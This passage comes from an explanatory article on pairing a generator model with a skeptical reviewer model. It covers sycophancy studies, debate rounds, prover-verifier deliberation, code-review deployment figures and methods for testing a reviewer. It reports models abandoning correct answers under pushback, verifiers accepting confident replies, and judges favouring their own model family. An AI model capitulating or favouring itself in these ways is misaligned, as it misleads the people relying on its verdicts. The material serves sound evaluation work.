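By Bayes' rule, the skeptic's acceptance of a suggestion multiplies the odds that it is right by the share of right suggestions the skeptic accepts divided by the share of wrong ones it accepts. For the skeptic in the example, this factor is 0.90 ÷ 0.30, or 3, which raises the odds from 4 to 1 to 12 to 1. If 150 of the 200 errors come from a misconception that both models share, the skeptic accepts 75% of the wrong suggestions. The factor drops to 1.2, and an accepted suggestion is about 83% likely to be right, compared with 80% before the check. When a claim rests on the shared misconception, such as the belief that the session library renews tokens automatically, both models accept it whether or not it is true, so their agreement is not evidence for it.

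More reviewers don't necessarily help. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), which describes a system for finding software flaws, reports that more than 80 agents unanimously endorsed a supposed flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, even though some of them had been assigned to attack the finding. A single empirical test showed that the flaw did not exist.

Acting on agreement is more reasonable when a mistake is easy to undo and other checks support the same conclusion. Meta's RADAR system approves low-risk code changes based on a model's review, eligibility rules, a risk score and deterministic checks. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that RADAR approves 60.31% of changes, and that engineers revert RADAR-approved changes a third as often as others. RADAR selects changes that were unlikely to fail anyway, so the lower revert rate doesn't show how much the model's agreement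 contributes.

### Checks that settle an objection

An operator who threw away every flagged suggestion in the example would lose 80 good ones. An objection is a reason to check the suggestion, best done with a method whose result doesn't depend on a model's opinion, such as a test, a calculation, a source lookup or a proof checker.

For the logout patch, a developer can write a test from the dates in the good objection. If the test fails on the submitted code, the fault is real, whoever found it. If it passes, that objection is answered, though the patch may have other faults. Somebody should compare the test with the requirements, because a model can write a test for something nobody asked for.

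Security researchers use the same approach. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) warns that a vulnerability report may bias a model that judges it. Its system therefore has a coding agent write a small program that tries to exploit the reported flaw, then runs that program in an isolated environment. When the system can't run the exploit, the final report lists the unresolved conditions.

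Checking citations takes both software and judgment. Suppose the generator writes that a trial found that a drug halved the risk of stroke, and gives a quotation and a DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication). A program can look up the DOI, compare the title, authors and year with the registry, and search the paper for the quoted words. If the DOI doesn't resolve or the words don't appear, the citation fails, and no model has to judge it. The search should ignore line breaks and hyphenation, or it will reject genuine quotations.

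A model then receives the claim and the passage with its surrounding paragraphs, and judges whether the passage supports the claim. A genuine quotation may not support it, for example because it describes only one group of patients or summarizes an earlier trial that the paper later disputes. If the program can't obtain the paper, it should record the result as "unresolved", not as a pass.

Even a decisive check settles only the claim it tests. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, gives the example of an equation. Substituting a value can prove that it is a solution, but can't show that the generator found all the solutions. Similarly, confirming that a citation is real and supports the claim doesn't rule out a later trial that found no benefit.

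### Limiting what a judge may overturn

When no test can settle the matter, the operator can still require evidence before acting on an objection. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad tested such a rule in *When the Judge Should Not Decide* in August 2026. For each question, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged a fixed set of answers from small models, either with full authority to choose or under the rule.

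On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, the system kept the majority answer by default. The judge's preferred answer could replace it only if that answer appeared word for word in the documents and the majority answer did not. If neither appeared, the system could use a newly derived answer that did.

| Method | HotpotQA (300 questions) | GSM8K arithmetic (500 questions) |
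|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 15.33% | 55.8% |
| Judge with full authority | 15.67% | 56.8% |
| Restricted rule | 17.33% | 58.2% |

The system answered five more questions correctly than the unrestricted judge on HotpotQA and seven more on GSM8K, but neither gain is statistically significant. The GSM8K result also doesn't test extracted evidence, because the system didn't use the judge's preference on arithmetic. It returned a fresh calculation that included a consistency check, or the majority answer if it couldn't read the calculation.

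A further 30 HotpotQA questions show the problem the rule is meant to prevent. The unrestricted judge got three right, fewer than the majority vote's six, while the restricted rule got eight. The restricted rule replaced the majority answer eight times and never replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The sample is tiny, and matching exact words rejects correct paraphrases and accepts words that appear in the documents for some other reason. It is still sensible to let a skeptic's objection override a suggestion only when the objection brings evidence that the suggestion lacks.

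### One reply from the generator

If no check can settle the objection, the generator can reply once. It can repair the suggestion, withdraw it, or supply a fact the skeptic didn't have. But it might withdraw a correct suggestion because the objection sounds convincing.

*Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) measured how often seven models abandoned a correct answer after being shown an argument for a wrong one. The test used 2,052 multiple-choice questions and arguments of one to ten sentences. GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4% of its correct answers, Qwen3.5-35B 17.5% and the small Llama-3.1-8B 97.3%. At GPT-5.1's rate, the generator in the example would give up about 19 of the 80 right suggestions that the skeptic flags. The models were tested with their reasoning modes off, so a generator that reasons before it replies may do better.

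All seven models also changed their answers more often, by 7.1 percentage points on average, when the prompt presented the argument as their own earlier work.

The wording of a challenge can do more harm than its content. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) reports a small test with 20 correct answers per model, in which GPT-5.2 abandoned 20% of its answers when asked "Are you sure?" It abandoned none after a critique of its reasoning, provided the critique didn't say that the model had been wrong before. The operator should therefore pass on the specific fault and the evidence for it, and ask whether it applies, without saying that the suggestion is wrong.

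Models also differ in how they respond to challenges. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed about 760,000 challenges to eleven leading models. One model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without any written work. A revised answer with no written work deserves more suspicion than one that shows where the first attempt failed.

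Only flagged suggestions should be challenged. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), small models under pushback abandoned correct answers at three to five times the rate at which they corrected wrong ones. The two rates became roughly equal at 7 to 8 billion parameters. At equal rates, challenging all 1,000 suggestions would make four right ones wrong for every wrong one it corrected. Challenging only the 220 flagged suggestions, most of which are wrong, would correct more than it made wrong.

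The skeptic can also back down when it shouldn't. If the generator's reply is added to the skeptic's conversation, the skeptic has to defend its earlier verdict. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) put models in a similar position by giving them a rival answer with its reasoning. GPT-4.1 adopted the rival answer 36.2% of the time when it came as a follow-up message and 26.5% of the time when the prompt showed both answers side by side.

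GPT-4.1 gave up fewer right answers in the side-by-side format than in conversation (13.4% compared with 23.5%), but it also accepted fewer corrections (39.7% compared with 49.0%). Across eight models, the rate of useful changes exceeded the rate of harmful ones by 24.6 percentage points side by side and 21.1 in conversation, a modest advantage for the side-by-side format. Kim and Khashabi recommend judging the disagreement in a new session, which for a skeptic means a fresh call that includes the suggestion, the objection and the reply together.

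### Prover-Verifier Deliberation

*Trust but Verify*, from May 2026, tested a more formal exchange called Prover-Verifier Deliberation. The prover (the generator) gives an answer, three to five sub-claims that can be checked separately, and a short paragraph of reasoning. The verifier (the skeptic) accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the least justified sub-claim. After a challenge, the prover defends the sub-claim or changes its answer. In the basic version, the verifier has 12 turns, and failing to reach a verdict within them counts as a rejection. The system reports an answer with high confidence only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed its answer during the exchange.

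In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 198 graduate-level science questions and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 challenged its answers. Haiku accepted 77% of the answers unrevised, and 84.2% of these were right, compared with 52.2% of the rest. Overall accuracy was 76.8%, about the same as the 78.8% Sonnet reached when it played both roles in a single call. The exchange therefore helped separate right answers from wrong ones but did not make the answers more accurate overall. Requiring at least one challenge before acceptance raised the accuracy of the accepted answers to 89.9% but reduced the share accepted to 65%.

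Simple voting sorted Sonnet's answers slightly better than deliberation did. All eight separate attempts agreed on 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those answers were right. Voting took eight calls per question, while deliberation took about three, or six with the compulsory challenge. The two methods also caught different errors. When all eight attempts agreed and the answer survived the compulsory challenge, it was right 96.3% of the time.

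The choice of verifier made a large difference. According to the paper, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite challenged answers but then accepted any confident-sounding reply from the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. The reported percentages imply that Flash-Lite held back about 8 of Gemini Pro's 11 wrong answers and 77 of its 187 right ones. GPT-5.5-pro kept up its challenges for much longer, and a higher share of the answers it held back were wrong, but that setup also allowed up to six attempts per question.

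On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, the answers Haiku accepted without revision were right less often than the others (15.2% compared with about 22%). The paper suggests that Haiku challenged answers it vaguely recognized and accepted those it couldn't evaluate at all. With a stronger pair, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accepted answers were right more often than the others, as expected (59.0% compared with 31.0%). In all these tests, the verifier also read the prover's paragraph of reasoning, which could have made it more lenient.

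### A new suggestion, then a person

If the reply doesn't settle the objection, the operator can ask for a new suggestion in a fresh session. The prompt can include any requirement that the first suggestion missed, but should leave out the suggestion itself, which could anchor the new one. If the new suggestion has the same disputed feature, that is weak evidence that the feature is right.

Asking the generator for new suggestions until the skeptic accepts one is dangerous. Suppose a task is so hard that the generator always gets it wrong, and the skeptic has an independent 30% chance of passing each wrong attempt. The chance that a wrong attempt passes is 66% within three attempts and 83% within five. One new suggestion is a reasonable limit, unless a decisive check can test every attempt.

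The next step is to ask a person. That person should receive the suggestion, the objection and its evidence, and the result of any check. A transcript of two models arguing would make the point of disagreement hard to find. The person may be the only one who can settle it, for example when the requirement is ambiguous and someone has to decide what the users need.

### What happens in further rounds

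A skeptical model that has to review the same item again may start to report faults that aren't there. Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, tested this on 30 items with 150 planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed each item, asked questions, received answers from a separate session and then reviewed it again.

| Average per item | One review | With a second round |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 2.64 | 3.03 |
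| False alarms | 5.23 | 8.47 |
| Recall | 52.9% | 60.7% |
| Precision | 29.7% | 20.4% |

False alarms rose by 62%. In a later paper Song wrote that this happened "without improving recall", but recall rose by about eight percentage points in the original figures. The second round produced about nine new false alarms for each new error it found, and on half of the items it found nothing new. Precision fell partly because the scoring counted repeated reports of the same error against the reviewer. Without the duplicates, precision still fell from about 34% to 26%.

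Song also saw the reviewer start criticizing the conversation instead of the item. In one pilot case, three of the four new findings were criticisms of the answers to the reviewer's questions. Telling the reviewer to ignore the answers reduced the problem only slightly.

Feedback from a skeptic that can't see the requirements can make a suggestion worse. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had a system revise its answers using feedback from a judge that couldn't see the constraints. The revised answers were worse than the originals, and on instruction-following tasks they got worse with every round.

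Experiments on debate show that agreement between models is less informative after they have conversed. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a small model exchange answers, and compared them with three copies that reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds. Debate raised accuracy by about one percentage point or less over an initial majority vote, but it made unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 points more common than reconsidering alone did. Over twelve rounds, the three debaters became equivalent to roughly one independent voter.

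The copies often seemed to choose an answer before reasoning. Batra and colleagues examined cases where a Qwen model changed its answer after seeing other copies' answers. When they interrupted the model before it had written any reasoning, it already gave the new answer in 65.4% of these cases, compared with 22.3% of cases where it changed its answer without seeing the other copies' answers.

Other results are less bleak but give no reason to add rounds. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), five GPT-4o agents made more helpful switches than harmful ones when a correct answer was available. Individual accuracy on disputed questions rose from 42.17% to 45.87%, but majority-vote accuracy over all questions stayed at 77.35%, and the exchange used 57% more tokens. In *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026), teams of ten small models used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens when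 debating as when self-correcting separately, for equal or lower accuracy. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found little benefit from more rounds, although more agents generally helped.

### What people do with objections

Reports from working systems count different things, and none of them gives the exact share of objections that are valid.

| System | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| CodeRabbit, a commercial code reviewer | Reviews that developers accepted | 36.4% |
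| OpenAI's reviewer, on code by Codex | Comments that led to a change | 46% |
| A reviewer at the manufacturer Beko | Comments marked as resolved | 73.8% |
| Anthropic's reviewer | Findings that engineers marked as incorrect | Under 1% |

According to *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026), developers rejected 56.3% of CodeRabbit's reviews, most commonly because a suggestion was invalid or didn't fit the project's coding practices. Some of the rejected objections may therefore have been correct but unwelcome. The Beko figure can instead overstate how many faults were fixed, since a developer can close a comment without fixing anything. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026), which cites the Beko figure, distinguishes closing a thread from fixing the fault.

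Anthropic's figure is the most favorable, but engineers may ignore a wrong finding without marking it as incorrect, so the share of valid findings could be well below 99%. Anthropic's agents also try to verify each bug before an engineer sees it, which probably removes many false alarms.

In vulnerability research, people now find flaws faster than they fix them. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, maintainers merged 69% of the patches from one AI program, while most flaws reported in bulk remain unfixed. A tested patch leaves the maintainer less work than a report alone.

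False alarms take up reviewers' time and can make them less careful with later flags. If each flag in the running example takes 15 minutes to investigate, the 220 flags take 55 hours, or about 24 minutes for each real fault. If only 5% of flags were real, each real fault would take five hours. A reviewer who has just read 19 bad reports has good reason to skim the twentieth, even if it is the real one. A reviewer who opens only half of the example's flags will miss about 70 of the 140 real faults the skeptic caught.

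According to *Refute-or-Promote*, the open-source project curl, which makes a widely used data-transfer tool, permanently closed its bug bounty, which paid outsiders for reporting flaws, after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. Milder complaints are common. In a survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 53% of developers reported overly long or complex AI comments and 39% reported too many. An operator can reduce the load on reviewers by merging duplicates, showing only objections with checkable evidence, and logging the rest.

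### A stopping rule

Each extra check adds false alarms. If every suggestion had to pass several independent checks as good as the one in the example, the results would be:

| Checks | Wrong suggestions accepted | Right suggestions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 80 |
| 2 | 18 | 152 |
| 3 | 5 | 217 |

Errors that every checker misses would pass however many checks there were, while the false alarms would still accumulate.

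Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyze a rule with a fixed number of rounds. The reviewer sets the standard for acceptance in advance and rejects the claim if a check fails or the rounds run out. Zhang et al. prove a limit on the chance of accepting a false claim, provided that each check has a known maximum chance of passing one. Sometimes that maximum can be worked out from the task. If a schedule must meet 20 requirements and breaks at least one, checking a random requirement misses the problem at most 95% of the time. A model's opinion has no such known maximum, so a skeptical model can follow the same rule, but the proven limit won't apply.

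For most work, a rule like this should be enough:

1. Each skeptic reviews the suggestion once, in a fresh session.
2. The operator runs a decisive check on every objection that allows one. The result closes the objection, and only new evidence can reopen it.
3. For any other serious objection, the generator replies once. A fresh session compares the objection and the reply, and either side needs evidence to prevail.
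4. If the fault is real or the dispute remains open, the generator produces one revised or new suggestion, which gets one review.
5. If a serious objection is still open after that, a person decides. Until then, nobody uses the suggestion.

Nobody has tested this exact sequence, and the limits of one reply and one new suggestion are judgment calls. A team with reliable, easy-to-run tests could allow many more attempts, because the tests would catch most of the bad ones.

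For the logout patch, the developer runs the day-40 test, sees it fail and asks the generator for a repair. The new version has to pass that test and the existing ones before a skeptic reviews it once more. If the skeptic's only objection then is that the renewal logic "may fail in edge cases", the developer logs it and can release the patch.

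## Testing the pair before relying on it

Published figures can't tell the developer with the logout patch whether the skeptic will miss 30% of the generator's wrong patches or 70%, because they come from other generators, prompts and code bases. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, found that the performance of review agents dropped by up to 25.5% between public repositories and one company's private ones. A useful test has to use the generator's own work:

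1. Collect past suggestions by the generator with known outcomes, including plenty of right ones.
2. Check the recorded outcomes, because some of them will be mistaken.
3. Use some of the suggestions to tune the prompt, and keep the rest for the final test.
4. Run the skeptic on the rest exactly as it will run in use.
5. Report the false acceptance rate and the false rejection rate separately, with the uncertainty of each.
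6. Read the objections to see whether the skeptic rejected wrong suggestions for the right reasons.

### Finding suggestions with known outcomes

Yang and colleagues built 1,000 test cases from bugs in the histories of public repositories. Some were bugs that a human reviewer had pointed out and the author had fixed before the change was merged. Others were found later, and the researchers traced each one to the change that had last modified the faulty lines. The agent received the repository as it stood at the time, without any later history, and nobody told it that there was a bug.

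The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, identified 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed, counting only its first five comments. A developer who tests a skeptical model only on errors that reviewers caught will therefore probably overestimate how many errors it can find.

These cases contain no changes known to be correct, so they can't measure false rejections. To measure those, the developer also needs correct suggestions, such as patches that pass thorough tests and have run for months without a fix.

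Mislabeled test cases can distort either error rate. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked 12 models to review modules written in Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. The modules came in 120 pairs, one correct and one buggy, and the models saw one module at a time. In six pairs, the "buggy" module was logically sound and failed its test only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six pairs produced 59 of the 118 apparent missed bugs and made the models seem especially likely to miss one generator's errors. Mahmud removed them and reported results for the other 114.

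Farrag found real defects in many supposedly correct programs, as well as heavy repetition. One benchmark's 533 pairs covered only 91 distinct requirements, so a single wrong label could count about six times. The developer should count distinct tasks and recheck the cases where the skeptic disagrees with the recorded outcome, along with a random sample of the other cases. Correcting only the disagreements can raise the skeptic's score but never lower it.

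### Running the skeptic as it will run

Small differences in setup can change the result considerably. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two models looked for 145 verified errors in manuscripts. They found 12.1% with an ordinary review prompt and 22.2% with a prompt that told them to check for errors. With the ordinary prompt, one of the models found 11% when given only the text and 6% when also given the figures.

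When Mahmud asked three models to write their reason before the verdict instead of after it, their accuracy rose by 8 percentage points on average. Since even the order of the answer matters, the test should use the same prompt, material, tools, reasoning setting and answer format that are planned for actual use.

The developer should also save the exact text that the skeptic receives and read some of it. Farrag discovered after the main run that the evidence attached to 389 of 1,036 programs was faulty, and had to repeat those reviews.

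### Why overall accuracy misleads

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges on 1,000 items, 83 of which violated a policy. The last column adds an imaginary judge that accepts everything.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged, out of 83 | 63 | 47 | 0 |
| Acceptable items flagged, out of 917 | 133 | 69 | 0 |
| Correct verdicts | 84.7% | 89.5% | 91.7% |
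| Balanced accuracy | 81% | 75% | 50% |

The useless judge gives the most correct verdicts because most items are acceptable. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of violations that the judge flags and the share of acceptable items that it passes. Collot and colleagues recommend it for comparing how often different models misbehave. But an operator choosing between judges A and B has to decide whether catching 16 more violations with A is worth 64 more false alarms. That depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, so the operator needs to see the two rates separately.

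A single accuracy score also doesn't show which kind of error a judge tends to make. The judges that Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested had similar overall accuracy, but on 124 questions where nearly all the setups agreed, GPT-5.5's errors were all false rejections and Gemini 3.7 Flash's were all false acceptances.

Separate rates also let the developer test equal numbers of right and wrong suggestions. If the skeptic in the running example judged 200 of each, it would accept 180 right ones and 60 wrong ones, so only 75% of the accepted suggestions would be right. The figure for actual use follows from the two rates and the generator's real accuracy:

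share right among accepted = r(1 − FR) ÷ [r(1 − FR) + (1 − r)FA]

Here r is the share of the generator's suggestions that are right, FR is the false rejection rate and FA is the false acceptance rate. With r at 0.80, FR at 0.10 and FA at 0.30, the result is 92.3%, as in the running example.

### How many suggestions to test

If the skeptic accepts 15 of 50 wrong suggestions, its measured false acceptance rate is 30%, but the true rate could easily be 20% or 40%. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for a proportion, gives the range:

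[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the measured share, n is the number of suggestions and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The last column below applies each range to the running example and treats the false rejection rate of 10% as exact.

| Wrong suggestions accepted | False acceptance rate | 95% interval | Share right among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of 50 | 30% | 19% to 44% | 89% to 95% |
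| 60 of 200 | 30% | 24% to 37% | 91% to 94% |

Testing four times as many suggestions makes the interval about half as wide. Because the generator is wrong only 20% of the time, the developer has to go through about 250 past suggestions to find 50 wrong ones, and about 1,000 to find 200. Fifty wrong suggestions are enough to identify a very poor skeptic, but not to choose between two similar skeptics.

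A perfect score is uncertain too. Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted none of Mahmud's 114 buggy modules, but its true rate of accepting buggy modules could still be about 3%.

The developer should decide before the test how large a difference would matter. Farrag set that margin at five percentage points of extra false rejections and measured an increase of 5.4 points with a longer prompt, with an interval from 4.0 to 6.7. The longer prompt clearly caused more false rejections, but because the interval includes five, Farrag couldn't tell from the data whether the increase reached the margin.

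### Natural and planted errors

Planting errors in good work takes little effort, and the developer knows exactly where each error is. The best comparison of planted and natural errors comes from Mahmud, who had both kinds for the same 42 chip designs. The natural errors were failed attempts by code-writing models, and each planted error changed a single operation, for example by swapping an operator. In total, the 12 reviewer models missed 28 of 504 natural errors (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). They rejected the correct versions of the designs about equally often in both tests (22% and 21%).

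Mahmud suggests that a planted error changes one visible spot, while a model's own error is part of code the model wrote to look right. If the same ratio held in the running example, a test with planted errors would give a false acceptance rate of about 10% instead of 30%. None of the reviewers came from the Qwen family, which wrote the faulty code, so the comparison doesn't test whether models are more lenient toward mistakes from their own family.

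Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, report a much larger gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored an F1 of 0.847 on 100 planted bugs and 0.066 on 50 real pull requests. Much of the drop may come from the length of the changes and the labels. The real changes had a median length of 117 lines, compared with 5 for the planted bugs. The researchers also treated the passages that a fix removed or changed as the locations of bugs, so harmless edits could count as missed bugs. The same model scored 0.364 on a different set of 50 real pull requests, with reference comments that people had selected.

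Planted errors can also differ in kind from real ones. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), a model wrote faulty programs that imitated students' work. People took 83.7% of them for human work, but the errors were mostly clean, single mistakes in conditions and boundaries, while real students' errors were more varied. A developer may not notice such a difference just by reading some of the planted errors.

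If a model from the generator's own family plants the errors, the test will probably miss the generator's blind spots, because a model can deliberately plant only the errors it can identify as errors. For example, if the generator were asked to add an error to the logout patch, it might change 30 days to 3. It wouldn't make the patch rely on the session library to renew tokens, because it treats the library as renewing them when it doesn't.

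The developer can collect natural errors fairly easily by giving the generator tasks that already have good tests and keeping the attempts that fail. These attempts are the generator's own fresh outputs, on which a model is most lenient toward its own work. Planted errors are still useful for rare faults and for a quick check after a change, and a skeptic that misses many of them is unlikely to do better on natural ones. The developer can also compare the two kinds directly, as *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) did for multiplication by searching 10,000 planted errors for the ones a model actually made.

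### Scoring written objections

A program can score verdicts, but a correct verdict may rest on a wrong reason. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of Mahmud's buggy modules but correctly explained only 41% of them.

It is hard to match objections to known errors automatically. Song's program gave an objection three points for naming the same line as the planted error, up to four for sharing keywords with the error's description, and one for naming the same type of error. An objection with at least two points counted as a match. A complaint about the name of a constant on the faulty line would therefore count as finding the bug. An accurate account of the bug might not count if it gave no line number and used different words from the description. The program also counted an objection as a false alarm if it identified a real defect that nobody had planted.

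A language model can do the matching instead, but it needs testing too. In *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), three models scored the same comments from nine review systems. They mostly agreed on which systems were better but not on the scores. For every system, GPT-5.4 rated comments as useful more often than the other two models did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the majority view of three experts on 71.7% of 60 comments, and the experts themselves often disagreed. Pereira and colleagues advise comparing systems only when the same model has scored them.

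Yang and colleagues had better results with a majority vote of three models. On 40 reviews, the vote's agreement with human labels was 0.89, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Their narrower question probably helped, since the models only had to determine whether a comment described one known bug.

Judges may also favor explanations from their own model family. Both models that checked explanations for Mahmud rated their own family's explanations higher, by up to 9 points. Farrag tested the judges on explanations whose quality was already known, including 30 rewritten to blame an unchanged line. The judges classified all of them correctly. With 50 wrong suggestions, the developer can avoid these problems by reading the objections personally, which takes under two hours at two minutes each.

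### Comparisons that isolate a cause

A test set can also help the developer decide how to set up the skeptic. The developer can attribute a difference in results to a change in the setup only if everything else stays the same.

| Purpose | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the pull of the reasoning | The reasoning is present or absent | Model, prompt, suggestions |
| Compare a fresh copy with another model | The model | Prompt, material, tools, suggestions |
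| Compare a mixed pair with two of a kind | Which models review | Total cost, rule for combining verdicts |

Because each comparison uses the same suggestions twice, the developer should count the verdicts that change. Suppose the skeptic accepts 60 of 200 wrong suggestions without the reasoning and 69 with it. The confidence intervals for these two rates overlap widely. But if 12 verdicts changed from rejection to acceptance and only 3 changed the other way, chance is an unlikely explanation. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time. This calculation is the exact McNemar test, which Mahmud used.

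A comparison between a fresh copy and another model is harder to control. Song's reviewers, for example, ran under different system instructions. A difference in ability can also look like a benefit of independence. To separate the two, the developer can have models A and B each review both models' errors. Suppose A accepts 40% of its own errors and 30% of B's, while B accepts 25% of A's errors and 15% of its own. B is then simply the stricter judge, by 15 points on both sets of errors. If B instead accepts 45% of its own errors, each model is 15 points more lenient than the other on its own mistakes. A developer who just wants to choose a skeptic for A needs only the reviews of A's errors.

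A fair test of two reviews compares three combinations: two reviews by a copy of the generator, two by the other model, and one by each. Without the second combination, the developer might credit variety for a gain that came from the other model's greater skill. The combinations should also cost the same, which Song couldn't check because the records gave token counts for only some of the models. If a review by the copy costs $0.10 and one by the other model costs $0.20, the developer should compare a mixed pair with three reviews by the copy. The developer also has to count each combination's false alarms, since two reviewers raise more false alarms than one does.

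### A test without known answers

Gorbett and colleagues describe a test that doesn't require known outcomes. The developer writes pairs of opposite claims, exactly one of which is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72." The generator and the skeptic judge each claim separately. If both models accept both claims, they have both accepted a false one, and the developer can count these cases without knowing which claim is false.

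In a worked example, two models judge 100 pairs of contradictory claims, one true and one false, and share an error on 10 pairs by both accepting the false claim. In 6 of these pairs, both models also accept the true claim, so the contradiction is visible. In the other 4, both reject the true claim, which looks the same as both being right to someone who doesn't know the answers. The test therefore proves that at least 6% of the pairs contain a shared error, while the actual figure is 10%.

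The visible fraction of shared errors varies too much for the developer to estimate how many are hidden. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in written verdicts, depending on the data. At those rates, six visible errors could mean a total of anywhere from about 8 to about 20 shared errors.

A low count proves even less, because a model that has learned to answer opposites consistently will rarely contradict itself, even if it is often wrong. If both models have wrongly learned that the session library renews tokens automatically, they will accept that claim and reject its opposite. The test can't detect this error, which is the kind the developer fears most.

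The pairs also need careful wording. "The patch fixes the logouts for some users" and "The patch fails for some users" can both be true, so a model that accepts both has made no mistake.

### Signs of a failing skeptic

A very low rate of objections is the easiest sign to notice. The skeptic in the running example flags 70% of wrong suggestions and 10% of right ones, so it should flag 22% overall. A better generator would lower that figure, but even a perfect one would have 10% of its suggestions flagged. A rate of 5% therefore means that the skeptic has become more lenient or the suggestions have become easier to judge.

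A checker can also approve nearly everything because it was asked the wrong question. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) studied explanations of refused applications. One applicant for public housing had too much money and also owned a suitable home, but the explanation mentioned only the money. An applicant who fixed only that would be refused again. Models that checked whether the stated reasons were correct passed nearly every explanation, while a strong model that checked whether following the explanation would work found the failures.

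A second warning sign is that the skeptical model raises objections without reasons that can be checked, even if developers like those objections. In a study by Pereira and colleagues, judges rated 78.0% of Gemini Code Assist's comments as useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known defects.

A third warning sign is a verdict that changes with the explanation or with an irrelevant detail. When Feng and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, even the best models gave inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of the hard cases. Across 13 models, more consistent judges tended to be more accurate. An unstable verdict is a good reason to look closer, though a judge can be consistent and still be wrong.

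### When to test again

A new version of either model calls for a new test. The share of bugs that Yang and colleagues' agent found rose from 47.7% to 71.9% in five months as successive Claude Opus models served as the reviewer. A new skeptic can also make more of one kind of mistake and fewer of the other while its accuracy stays about the same. A new generator makes different errors, so the developer has to collect new examples. Changes to the prompt, the answer format, the reasoning setting, the material or the kind of task also justify a test. Companies may update a hosted model without changing its name, so it is sensible to repeat a short test every month or so.

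Errors found after the skeptic passed them are worth adding to the test set, but the developer should score them separately. The old skeptic missed all of them, so almost any replacement would look better on them.
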